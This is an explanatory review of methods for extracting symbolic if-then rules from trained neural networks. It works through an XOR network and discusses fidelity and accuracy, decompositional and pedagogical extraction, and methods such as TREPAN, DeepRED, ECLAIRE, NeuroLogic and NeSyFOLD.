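# Extracting symbolic rules from the activations of trained neural networks: which networks allow it, and why safety researchers seldom do it

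## What does it mean to extract rules from a network's activations?

Rule extraction is the attempt to restate what a trained neural network computes in a readable symbolic form, such as if-then rules, a logical formula or a short program. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Anyone with access to the network can print the weights, but they explain very little. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, warned that networks might never reach their full potential without some means of explanation. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, reviewed their reasons. Users want to know how a system reached a decision. Operators in safety-critical work such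 as air traffic control or surgery need to inspect its internal states. Rules might also help people verify software, predict where a network will generalise badly, and find regularities in the data that nobody had noticed.

### Neurons, layers and activation patterns

A neuron multiplies each of its numerical inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through a fixed function to produce its activation. The teaching text *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* presents three common functions: the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, the similar tanh, and the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which is max(0, z). Researchers in this field describe neurons as on or off, which suits ReLU because the neuron outputs exactly 0 (off) when z is zero or less and outputs z (on) when z is positive.

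A network's neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the features of a case, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel. One or more hidden layers transform these features, and an output layer gives the result. In a feed-forward network, the numbers move only from input to output.

For a given input, the activation pattern of a layer records which of its neurons are on and which are off, or which are above and below set thresholds. A layer of 20 neurons has up to 2^20 on/off patterns, a little over a million. The pattern omits how strongly each neuron is on. Some such loss is hard to avoid, because a rule needs statements that are either true or false. One such statement, called a hidden predicate, is "Neuron 7 is above 0.4". El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, observe that methods which work neuron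 by neuron assume discrete activation values after training. That assumption causes most of the problems in the example below.

### A network small enough to read in full

The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* contains a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

Let the output be "yes" when y is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise. If each input is Boolean (0 or 1), there are only four cases.

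| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Activation pattern | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | both off | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | h1 on, h2 off | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | h1 on, h2 off | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | both on | 0 | no |

This is the exclusive-or function, XOR, a standard example because, as *Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025) recounts, no linear model can compute it. For a single weighted sum, the values at (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to the same total as the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first pair cannot both reach a threshold that the second pair both miss. The hidden layer lets the network compute XOR.

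The table yields three rules about the network's hidden units: h1 on and h2 off implies yes, both off implies no, and both on implies no. h2 is never on while h1 is off, because x1 + x2 cannot exceed 1 without also exceeding 0.

So far the rules refer only to neurons. Grounding them means saying what each hidden predicate stands for. On Boolean inputs, h1 is on exactly when at least one input is 1, and h2 is on exactly when both are. Replacing the neurons with these meanings turns the rule for "yes" into "x1 or x2, but not both".

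### The forms a description can take

The same function fits each of the main symbolic forms.

| Form | What it is | "x1 or x2, but not both" in that form |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | conditions, each with an output | if x1 and not x2, then yes; if x2 and not x1, then yes; otherwise no |
| Disjunctive normal form | an "or" of several "ands" | (x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1) |
| M-of-N rule | a count of how many of N conditions hold | exactly 1 of {x1, x2} |
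| Decision tree | a branching series of tests | test x1, then test x2 on either branch |
| Finite automaton | a fixed set of states, with moves between them as symbols arrive | start in "even", switch state at every 1, yes if the last state is "odd" |
| Program | a sequence of instructions | add x1 and x2; return yes if the sum is 1 |

The choice of rule format matters much more as the number of inputs grows beyond two. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* gives the M-of-N condition 2-of-{a, not b, c}, which takes three conjunctions in disjunctive normal form: (a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c). Written the same way, "at least 5 of these 10 conditions" takes 252. The automaton in the table needs only two states to classify strings of any length by whether the number of 1s is odd, whereas disjunctive normal form needs 524,288 conjunctions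 for strings of 20 symbols. Automata suit networks that read sequences, and Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* treats them as a separate, narrower branch of extraction, tied to the recognition of formal languages.

Continuous inputs need numeric conditions. A propositional rule can test one feature at a time ("age above 60"), while an oblique rule compares a weighted sum of several features with a limit. Programs are the most flexible form, but their flexibility can mislead. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, illustrates programs with a toy score that adds 2 for fever and 1 for cough, then returns yes if the total is at least 2. Each step is easy to follow, but a reader may not notice at first that the cough line never changes the result, so the program is equivalent to "if fever, then yes".

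### Where the rules break

The formulas for h1, h2 and y also work when x1 and x2 are not 0 or 1. For example, the inputs (0.5, 0.6) sum to 1.1, so h1 = 1.1 and h2 = 0.1. Both neurons are on, so the rules predict "no". But y = 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so the network outputs "yes".

The rule for "yes" does not apply to this input, because it covers only cases with h2 off. But it fails on (0.1, 0.2), where h1 is on at 0.3 and h2 is off, because y = 0.3 is below 0.5.

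Both failures have the same cause. The activation pattern determines which formula the network applies, but that formula's value can still fall on either side of the threshold. When only h1 is on, y equals x1 + x2; when both neurons are on, y equals 2 − x1 − x2. The output is therefore "yes" exactly when x1 + x2 is between 0.5 and 1.5. The rules put the boundaries at 0 and 1, but they still agree with the network on all four Boolean inputs.

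A set of rules can thus match all the observed activations and still be false of the network. Being true for every input is a much stronger requirement, and it has two parts. Rules are sound if they derive only what the network outputs, and complete if they derive all of it. Over real-valued inputs, the rule "h1 on and h2 off implies yes" is neither, because it wrongly includes (0.1, 0.2) and leaves out (0.5, 0.6). Changing the first condition to "h1 is at least 0.5", with h2 still off, makes the rule sound but leaves it incomplete. Changing both conditions, to "h1 is at least 0.5 and h2 is at most 0.5", makes it both sound and complete.

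The problem was therefore the choice of hidden predicates, and better thresholds fixed it. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) contrasts older extraction methods, which approximate a trained network, with networks that can be read exactly as a formula, and claims that the approximation brings an "irreducible fidelity gap". That seems too strong as a general law, since the threshold rule describes an ordinary ReLU network exactly, though one with only two hidden neurons. Algebra was enough to prove the rule here, but proving that a rule holds for every input to a larger network is a separate research problem, which *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) addresses.

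### Fidelity and accuracy

When proof is out of reach, researchers measure agreement on a sample. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output:

fidelity = (number of inputs where rules and network agree) / (number of inputs tested)

Fidelity depends on the test inputs. The XOR rules have a fidelity of 100% on the four Boolean inputs, but only 50% on points spread evenly over the square between 0 and 1, which is no better than random guessing. The rules wrongly give "yes" where x1 + x2 is below 0.5, an eighth of the square, and wrongly give "no" where the sum is between 1 and 1.5, another three eighths.

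Accuracy measures how often the rules match the correct labels, regardless of what the network outputs. Suppose the XOR network had been meant to compute plain "or", which gives "yes" for (1, 1). The network would then be wrong on one of the four Boolean inputs. The extracted rules would share the error, so their accuracy would be 75% while their fidelity stayed at 100%. This is the right outcome for anyone who wants to know what the network does, because rules that corrected the mistake would hide it.

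Craven and Shavlik reported both measures for TREPAN, their algorithm for extracting decision trees. They tested it on heart-disease records, votes in the US Congress and two DNA tasks: finding promoters, which are sites where a cell starts reading a gene, and finding stretches that code for proteins. The figures below are percentages of test examples.

| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of extracted tree | Fidelity of tree to network |
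|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

In the promoter row, the tree was correct more often than it agreed with the network. Their accuracies differed by only three points, but they disagreed on 14.3% of examples. Since there are only two classes, one of them was right each time they disagreed. The accuracies imply that the network was right and the tree wrong on about 8.7% of all examples, and the reverse on about 5.7%.

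Confusing the two measures has practical consequences. In *From MLPs to Logic*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie extracted 14 rules from a network that classified breast tumours with 94% accuracy. The full rule set was 89% accurate, and deleting three rules raised that to 92%. The smaller set is a better classifier but not necessarily a better description of the network, because the network may follow a rule that is wrong about tumours.

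### Meaning to a person

The threshold rule for the XOR network holds for every input, but its grounding is now "x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 1.5", which is harder to remember than "one or the other, but not both". It also means little to a reader who doesn't know what x1 and x2 measure. Stan and colleagues point out that symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability. Interpretability also depends on size, the choice of logical form, and the link to concepts the reader already has.

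One example comes from Diederich's own experiments with support vector machines, another kind of opaque trained classifier, which had learned to sort business news by topic. One extracted rule assigns an article to "other topic" if eleven word stems, including "oil", "jordan", "long" and "hous", all stay below their individual frequency limits. Anyone can check whether an article satisfies the rule, but it is hard to say what the rule is about. Researchers nevertheless tend to measure comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions, because counting is easy. Craven and Shavlik counted the nodes and symbols in their trees and acknowledged that these counts stood in for something they could not readily measure.

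### Intervention

A rule can be true for every input and still mention neurons that don't affect the output. For example, we can add a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), to the XOR network and give it an output weight of 0, so that it contributes nothing to y. It turns on and off exactly when h2 does, so every true rule about h2 stays true if we replace h2 with h3.

However many inputs we observe, we need an intervention to tell the two neurons apart. Intervening means changing an input feature or an internal activation and checking whether the output changes. At the input (1, 1), setting h2 to 0 raises y from 0 to 2 and turns "no" into "yes", while setting h3 to 0 leaves y unchanged. Setting an activation to zero is a form of ablation, which *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) uses to tie rules to neurons in far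 larger systems. Interventions on inputs are older and need no access to the network's internals.

A weakness of ablation is that it can put a network in a state the network never enters by itself. Here, no input makes h1 equal 2 while h2 equals 0. The result is evidence about how the parts connect, but it may not carry over to normal operation.

### The 1995 taxonomy and the field since

Andrews and colleagues compared extraction methods along five dimensions: the expressive power of the rules, their quality, how much computation the method needs, how well it carries over to other networks, and "translucency", or how much it uses the network's internals. The field's standard vocabulary comes from translucency.

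Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output neuron, then merge them into rules from inputs to outputs. The reading of the XOR network above was decompositional because it started with a rule about h1 and h2 and then made a substitution. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, clarified this approach by casting extraction as a learning problem, in which a second algorithm queries the network and learns rules from its outputs. TREPAN works this way. Applied to XOR, a pedagogical method could find "x1 or x2, but not both" without ever computing h1. The mixed class, which Andrews and colleagues called eclectic, uses the network's internals but states its rules directly between inputs and outputs. One such method, DEDEC,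 analyses the weights to rank the input features that the rules should consider.

Only decompositional and mixed methods can provide information about a network's activations. A pedagogical rule set may match the network's outputs on every test and still arrive at them differently from the network.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first extraction method to 1988, the year of Stephen Gallant's work on "connectionist expert systems", whose threshold neurons encode conjunctions of conditions. By 1992 others were extracting finite automata from recurrent networks, which read sequences one symbol at a time. Many papers appeared through the 1990s, but fewer followed, perhaps because interest in neural networks fell. The number rose again once deep learning led people to complain often that networks were opaque. Most of the 81 methods in El Mekkaoui and colleagues' review of feed-forward networks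 suit shallow ones.

Stan and colleagues treat extraction as one branch of symbolic explainable AI, which also includes methods that impose rules during training and hybrid systems that run symbolic reasoning as part of the model. Of the 273 studies they included, from January 2017 to June 2025, 79 extract symbols from a trained network, 71 inject them during training and 123 are hybrids. Extraction has held roughly level, with 37 studies in 2020–2022 and 35 from 2023 to June 2025. Hybrids rose from 46 to 69 between the same periods, as researchers turned from explaining trained networks to building in symbolic parts from the start.

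## How are if-then rules extracted from feed-forward networks?

Most automatic methods for extracting rules from feed-forward networks take the same two steps used by hand on the small XOR network in the previous section. They find the conditions that switch each neuron on, then replace the neurons with statements about the inputs. The methods differ in how they find the conditions and in what they assume about the activations.

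### One unit at a time

Researchers in the 1990s usually called neurons units, and many of their methods produced a separate rule for each one. Suppose a unit has four inputs, A to D, each either +1 (true) or −1 (false). The weights are 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and −2.0, and the bias is −2.0. If A, B and C are true, the weighted inputs and bias add up to at least 2.1 + 1.9 + 2.0 − 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 whatever D is, so "A and B and C" guarantees that the unit is on. A subset search tries such combinations one after another and, in this example, finds three more: "A and B and not D", "A and C and not D", and "B and C and not D".

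*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the earliest methods of this type, Fu's KT algorithm of 1991. It sorts the inputs by the sign of their weights, because an input with a positive weight can help switch the unit on only when the input is true, and one with a negative weight only when it is false. This greatly reduces the number of combinations to check, but 20 inputs still leave about a million.

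The four rules above amount to one M-of-N rule, "at least 3 of {A, B, C, not D}". Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, found such rules without searching through subsets. They used the fact that each M-of-N rule corresponds to a simple pattern of weights, which they called a template. In a template, the N inputs in the rule have weight p, or −p if the rule negates them, and all other inputs have weight 0. The bias is (1 + N − 2M)p, which for a 3-of-4 rule is −p. The value of p that brings the template closest to the unit's real weights is

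p = (sum of the N weights, ignoring signs + (1 + N − 2M) × bias) / (N + (1 + N − 2M)²)

For the example, this gives (8.0 + 2.0) / (4 + 1) = 2.0. The template's weights are 2, 2, 2 and −2 with a bias of −2, which almost exactly match the unit's. The method fits each template this way and keeps the nearest. A unit with 20 inputs could compute more than 46 billion M-of-N rules, but only 110 templates need checking, because the best template for a given N always uses the N largest weights.

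The extracted rules can be simple. In one standard test, the correct answer is "yes" when exactly two of six attributes have their first value. The network had two hidden units. According to the extracted rules, the first unit is on when at least two of the six attributes have their first value, and the second is on when at least three do. The output is on when the first unit is on and the second is off. These rules classified all 432 test cases correctly. On voting records from the US Congress, a rule based on seven votes identified a member's party 95.9% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the network.

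The method did less well at finding promoters in DNA. Its single rule, which required at least five matching nucleotides, was 87.6% accurate, compared with 94.2% for the network. An earlier method by Towell and Shavlik had reached 93–96% accuracy on this task, but it used five rules that compared weighted sums of matches with a threshold. Alexander and Mozer doubted that such rules were fully symbolic.

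All of these methods assume that units are nearly always fully on or fully off. In the example, suppose that A, B and C are hidden units with activations of 0.3, and that D is +1. If "true" means above zero, three of the four conditions hold and the rule predicts that the unit is on. But the sum is 1.8 − 2.0 − 2.0 = −2.2, so the unit is off. Alexander and Mozer treated a small p as a warning, because small weights leave a unit in the middle of its range. For one of their test problems, they also added a penalty during training that pushed hidden activations towards the extremes. This makes extraction easier, but only people who can still choose how to train the network can use it.

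### Passing ranges of values through the layers

Thrun objected in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that most existing networks do not meet these conditions. In a distributed representation, a concept is spread over many units and no single unit has a clear meaning, so writing one rule per unit makes little sense. Thrun's validity interval analysis works on the whole network. It gives each unit a range of possible activations and narrows the ranges until they settle or contradict each other.

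The method tries to prove a rule by assuming it is false and looking for a contradiction. The XOR network computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2, and outputs "yes" when y is at least 0.5. One candidate rule is "if x1 is between 0.6 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 0.4, then yes". If this rule is false, some input in those ranges makes y less than 0.5.

| Step | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 |
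|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from the inputs | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Backward from y < 0.5 | 1.05 to 1.3 | 0.6 to 1.3 | 0.05 to 0.4 |
| Forward again | 1.05 to 1.3 | 1.05 to 1.3 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Backward again | above 1.275 and below 1.1 | below 1.1 | above 0.275 |

The second line follows because y can be below 0.5 only if h1 is less than 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3 and h2 is more than (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.05. By the last line, the sum of the inputs would have to be both above 1.275 and below 1.1, which is impossible, so the rule holds at every point in the box. In larger networks, linear programming computes the bounds. It is a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under constraints.

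This method requires only that each unit's activation never falls as its summed input rises, which is true of the sigmoid, tanh and ReLU. It does not determine which rules to try. Thrun started from a single case, whose classification is certain, and enlarged the box around it as long as the proof still succeeded. Another approach starts with the rule "everything is in this class" and splits the box whenever the proof fails.

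Thrun tested the method on a network with five hidden units that modelled a robot arm. The rules had to separate safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One rule required only that the second joint be at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees, and this covered 17.1% of all positions. But the boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, and boxes fit a curve badly. According to Thrun's table, 100 rules covered 47.8% of the space and 10,000 covered 84.4%. (The text gives a much better figure, 11 rules for half the space, which is hard to reconcile with the table.)

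The analysis can also fail to prove a true rule, because treating each layer separately discards information about which activations occur together. In the first line of the table, the ranges allow h1 = 0.6 with h2 = 0.4, although no input produces that pair. In this example a second pass made up for the lost information, but Thrun warned that it may not in general. The paper remarks that "Neural networks are their own best description" and doubts that any technique will map arbitrary networks accurately into compact rules.

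*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets the ranges for its rules from the activation function itself. It trains a small network to imitate a larger one, using smooth curves (Bernstein polynomials) in place of ReLU. Training adjusts the shape of each neuron's curve. The curve's turning points divide the neuron's inputs into ranges where the activation only rises or only falls, and these ranges become candidate conditions for rules. ReLU has only one such breakpoint. Using the rules lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The rules describe the small network, so they omit anything it failed to copy from the larger one.

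### Layer by layer, and why the rules multiply

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) introduced a method for extracting rules from networks with several hidden layers, at a time when most methods handled only one. The method works backwards from the output. It first trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from the activations of the last hidden layer, and reads rules off the branches. For each condition in those rules, such as "neuron 7 is above 0.4", it trains another tree to predict when the condition holds from the activations one layer down. It repeats this step until the conditions refer only to input features.

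The number of rules multiplies when the method combines the rules from different layers. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and the tree for each condition yields four rules with two conditions each. Each condition can then be satisfied in four ways, so the original rule becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules with up to six conditions each. If the next layer down behaves in the same way, each of the 64 becomes 4^6 = 4,096, for a total of 262,144. Some of these will contradict themselves or repeat others, but the method has to build them before it can remove them.

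Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect on an XOR task with ten features, each a random number from 0 to 1. The correct label is the XOR of the first two features after rounding, and the other eight are irrelevant. An improved version of DeepRED extracted an average of 9,150 rules from a network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons, with a standard deviation of about 16,000 over five runs. Decision trees are very sensitive to small changes in their training data, and multiplication amplifies the resulting differences. Many of the rules also depended on the irrelevant features.

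Their own method, ECLAIRE, avoids the multiplication by replacing whole rules instead of single conditions. For each hidden layer, it learns rules from that layer's activations to the network's output. It then checks whether a rule's complete "if" part is true for each training example, and trains one decision tree to predict this directly from the input features. If two rules yield 5 and 7 replacements, the result has 12 rules. The final rules vote on the answer. On the XOR task, ECLAIRE produced 87 rules in 4 seconds, while DeepRED took over 6 minutes.

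ECLAIRE uses the hidden activations to find useful groupings of the training examples, then discards the activations, so the finished rules mention only input features. These rules may be enough for users who want to know what the network does, but they don't show how one hidden layer produces the next, which is the most interesting part for anyone studying how the network works.

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, keep that part. Their system leaves each layer's rules as they are and links them in a logic program, which they say grows only in proportion to the size of the network. For a small XOR network with two hidden layers, the program runs as follows:

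1. The output is 0 if neuron 0 in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
2. That condition holds if neuron 1 in the first hidden layer is at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
3. Neuron 1 is at most 0.223 when both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 when both are 1.

On the ten-feature XOR task, the program was 94% accurate and the network 96.3%. On a harder version with three relevant features, the figures were 83.4% and 91.9%. Trieu and Son also counted how often each hidden neuron appeared in the rules. Few appeared often, so they trained a new network with 10 hidden neurons instead of 128, and it was just as accurate. ECLAIRE's output could not have supported this practical use of rules about activations. However, both tasks are synthetic, and the main XOR experiment used networks with a single hidden layer, so there were few layers to link.

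Deeper networks may not have simple rules to find in every layer. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports that extracting M-of-N rules layer by layer from several deep networks often produced no rules for the internal layers that were both accurate and reasonably simple.

### How much do the hidden layers add?

*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) starts with a pedagogical rule set, learned only from the network's inputs and outputs. It then searches the hidden layers for activations that predict where this rule set disagrees with the network. It restates what it finds in terms of the inputs, and keeps a new rule only if fidelity rises. It chooses the rules by linear programming with a penalty for every rule and condition, which keeps the sets very small.

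The table gives fidelity in percent, with the average number of rules in brackets. MB-ER and MB-HIST are breast-cancer tasks with about 1,000 features each, and MAGIC involves detecting gamma rays with a telescope. C5.0 is an ordinary decision-tree learner that sees only the network's inputs and outputs. The CGXplain column comes from Hemker and colleagues, and the rest from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues.

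| Task | C5.0 | DeepRED (improved) | ECLAIRE | CGXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0 (1) | 88.1 (9,150) | 91.4 (87) | 92.4 (3.6) |
| MB-ER | 93.0 (22) | 92.3 (4,141) | 94.7 (48) | 94.7 (5.9) |
| MB-HIST | 89.3 (13) | 89.3 (599) | 89.4 (30) | 89.6 (6.8) |
| MAGIC | 85.4 (58) | 81.0 (5,143) | 87.4 (396) | 91.5 (7.4) |

C5.0 fails on XOR because it needs a better search, more than because it lacks access to the activations. It builds its tree one test at a time, and neither of the two relevant features is informative alone, so it returns an empty rule. The hidden layers have already combined these features, which makes the XOR row look like strong evidence for looking inside the network. However, the pedagogical half of CGXplain also reaches 92.4% here, and the hidden layers add no rules.

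On the other three tasks, using the hidden layers raises CGXplain's fidelity by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points, less than the usual variation between runs. ECLAIRE's fidelity is 0.1 to 2 points higher than C5.0's on these tasks, but it takes roughly 3 to 20 times as long. On a task that involves recognising 26 letters, ECLAIRE's fidelity was 55.7%, lower than C5.0's 60.3%. MB-HIST is a weak test because 91.3% of its examples belong to one class. Always predicting that class would be more accurate than any rule set either paper extracted.

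There is little reason to read a network's activations if the goal is only a short rule set that predicts its outputs. Methods that read activations are worth using for what they reveal about the network's internal workings. Pedagogical methods, which use only the network's inputs and outputs, also continue to improve. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves rule sets by repeated mutation and recombination, selecting those that best match a network's outputs with the fewest conditions. When the original training data were unavailable, using random inputs instead reduced performance only a little.

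### NeuroLogic: from activation patterns to rules

NeuroLogic, a method by Geng and colleagues, keeps the hidden neurons in its rules and interprets them later. It handles one class at a time.

The method first looks for neurons that are typical of the class. In the experiments on flowers and handwritten digits described below, a neuron counted as on for a class if at least 95% of the class's examples activated it. Neurons that were on for only one class then stood in for that class's output. The method ranked neurons in the preceding layer by their average contribution (activation times weight) to these stand-ins and kept the top k, with k = 3 for the flowers and k = 10 for the digits.

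Each chosen neuron needs a threshold t that turns its activation into a true-or-false statement. NeuroLogic scores possible thresholds by purity:

purity(t) = (share of the class's examples with activation at least t) + (share of all other examples with activation below t)

If 90% of the class's examples reach the threshold and 90% of the others do not, purity is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. A perfect separation scores 2. A threshold of 0 scores 1 for a ReLU neuron, because every example reaches it. Since the formula adds shares rather than counts, a large class does not outweigh a small one. The method tries evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and the neuron's mean activation on the class, and keeps the one with the highest purity. The result is a hidden predicate such as P1, "neuron 1's activation is at least t1".

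Next, NeuroLogic records which predicates are true for each example of the class. Geng and colleagues illustrate this with four predicates and five examples:

| Example | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | true | false |
| 3 | true | true | true | false |
| 4 | true | true | false | true |
| 5 | true | true | false | true |

Joining the three distinct patterns with "or" gives a rule in disjunctive normal form: the input belongs to the class if (P1 and P2 and P3 and P4) or (P1 and P2 and P3 and not P4) or (P1 and P2 and not P3 and P4). Each bracketed group is a clause. The formula simplifies to "P1 and P2, and at least one of P3 and P4".

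A rule of this sort lists only observed patterns, so it doesn't cover an input with a new one, such as P1 false and the rest true. The network also isn't guaranteed to give the same output for every input with a listed pattern. (Prophecy, another tool that extracts rules from activation patterns, tries to prove that its rules hold.) The list can also become very long. For the digits, Geng and colleagues deleted patterns with fewer than three true predicates, which occurred in very few examples. For the flowers, they merged patterns into shorter, more general rules, which are easier to read but can also cover patterns that nobody has observed.

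The last step is grounding, which relates the predicates to the network's input. A predicate about the first hidden layer compares a weighted sum of input features with a limit, and an optimiser can approximate a group of these predicates by ranges of single features. For deeper layers in image networks, Geng and colleagues used intervention, masking part of the image and checking whether the predicate switched from true to false.

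### What NeuroLogic found

The smallest test used measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species and a network with two hidden layers of 12 neurons. One extracted rule was "P5 and P6 and P9 implies *virginica*". No neuron was specific to *versicolor*, and the rules classify a flower as that species when five predicates that indicate the other species are absent. The rules made the same number of each kind of error as the network. Once rewritten in terms of petal length and width, they were 95.8% accurate, compared with 96.7% for a decision tree trained directly on the flower measurements.

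The network for handwritten digits had four layers of 256 neurons, and DeepRED crashed on it every time. NeuroLogic's rules were 89.4% accurate on new images, compared with 97.6% for the network, but they averaged 1,637 clauses per digit, too many for anyone to read. The individual predicates were easier to understand, since many resembled templates for a whole digit or half of one. When Geng and colleagues replaced the predicates with explicit template matching, accuracy fell to 83.4%.

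They also applied the method to ResNet-50, a large image classifier, using 15 predicates per class from the layer just before the output. The rules were 71.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the network. By masking image regions, they arrived at statements such as "nose and ears and legs implies English springer", which fitted all 892 images of that breed they examined. Taken literally, this rule is too broad, because other dogs also have noses, ears and legs. The hidden predicates must respond to something more specific than their names suggest.

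Geng and colleagues looked for other methods to compare with, but found that most do not scale to networks of this size. Their paper therefore does not show how NeuroLogic would do against ECLAIRE or CGXplain. The figures for digits and images are also accuracies, so they do not measure how often the rules agree with the network.

On ResNet-50, the rules cover only the last step of the computation. Their predicates are about the activations that enter the final layer, after earlier layers have turned pixels into something like noses and ears. Masking shows which part of an image a predicate depends on, but not how the network computed those activations from the pixels. Geng and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind large language models, commonly end in the same kind of layer when they classify, though they did not test one. The same procedure could probably produce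 rules for a transformer, but those rules would also leave out most of the computation.

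## How do image networks yield rules about things a person can name?

A rule about a single pixel makes no sense to a person, unlike a rule about a patient's age. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, consists of 150,528 numbers. The rule "If pixel 20,311 is brighter than 0.6, then bedroom" might fit a set of training photographs, but it would stop working if the camera moved slightly to the left. Rules about images need conditions that stay true wherever an object appears in the picture. Most methods look for such conditions in the filters of a convolutional neural network (CNN), long the standard type of image network.

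### Why a filter can serve as a predicate

A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Each position yields a weighted sum and then an activation, and these activations form a grid called a feature map. For example, a filter with two weights, −1 and +1, followed by ReLU, turns the pixel row 0 0 1 1 1 into the outputs 0, 1, 0, 0. It is active only where a dark pixel (0) is followed by a bright one (1). Moving the edge one pixel to the right gives the row 0 0 0 1 1 and the outputs 0, 0, 1, 0. A rule about the third pixel would treat the two rows differently, but "this filter is active somewhere" is true of both.

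Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so responses to edges can combine into responses to textures and then to objects. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) relies on an earlier finding that networks trained to recognise scenes develop object detectors in their last convolutional layer. If filter 12 in that layer responds to beds, a person could read the hidden predicate "filter 12 is on" as "there is a bed".

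### From filters to default rules

NeSyFOLD first reduces each feature map to one number, its norm: the square root of the sum of its squared activations. This discards where the pattern appeared and how often. The filter counts as on for an image if the norm exceeds a threshold, which in the experiments was

threshold = 0.6 × (mean norm over the training images) + 0.7 × (standard deviation of the norms)

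If a filter's norms average 10 with a standard deviation of 5, its threshold is 6 + 3.5 = 9.5. This formula doesn't use the classes, unlike NeuroLogic, described in the previous section, which chooses the threshold that best separates one class from the rest.

The result is a table of ones and zeros with a row for each image and a column for each filter. An algorithm called FOLD-SE-M learns rules from it. Suppose the table contains these six images:

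| Image | Filter 12 | Filter 30 | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | bedroom |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | bedroom |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | bedroom |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | hotel room |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | kitchen |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | kitchen |

To describe bedrooms, the algorithm looks for a condition that covers many bedrooms and few other scenes. "Filter 12 is on" covers all three bedrooms and wrongly includes the hotel room. The algorithm then swaps the roles of right and wrong examples and learns what distinguishes the mistake, which here is filter 30. The outcome is a default rule with an exception:

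- The scene is a bedroom if filter 12 is on, unless exception 1 applies.
- Exception 1 applies if filter 30 is on.

A default rule can have exceptions, much as people assume that a bird can fly unless it is a penguin. Each exception has its own rule, so it can have several conditions and further exceptions. One setting limits how many wrong images a default may cover for each right one, and another sets the minimum number of images a rule must cover. The finished rules are ordered, and the first one that applies decides the class.

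NeSyFOLD then replaces every layer after the last convolutional one with the rules. The procedure doesn't use the weights of the replaced layers, so the rules can match what those layers output without showing how they compute it.

### Naming the filters

At this point the rules still refer to numbered filters. In ERIC, an earlier system by Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, people named each filter by looking at the images that activated it most. NeSyFOLD automates this step using photographs in which annotators have labelled every pixel with the object it belongs to. For each filter, it takes the ten images whose feature maps have the highest norms and overlays each map on its image to highlight the region where the filter responded. It then calculates the share of highlighted pixels that belongs to each object.

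Many filters respond to more than one kind of object, so a filter's label includes every object whose score is within a set margin of the highest. Padalkar and colleagues describe a filter that scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers. With a margin of 0.1, its label is "cabinets1_door1", where the numbers distinguish it from other filters with the same name. If filter 12 scored highest for beds and filter 30 for suitcases, the example above would become "bedroom if there is a bed, unless there is a suitcase".

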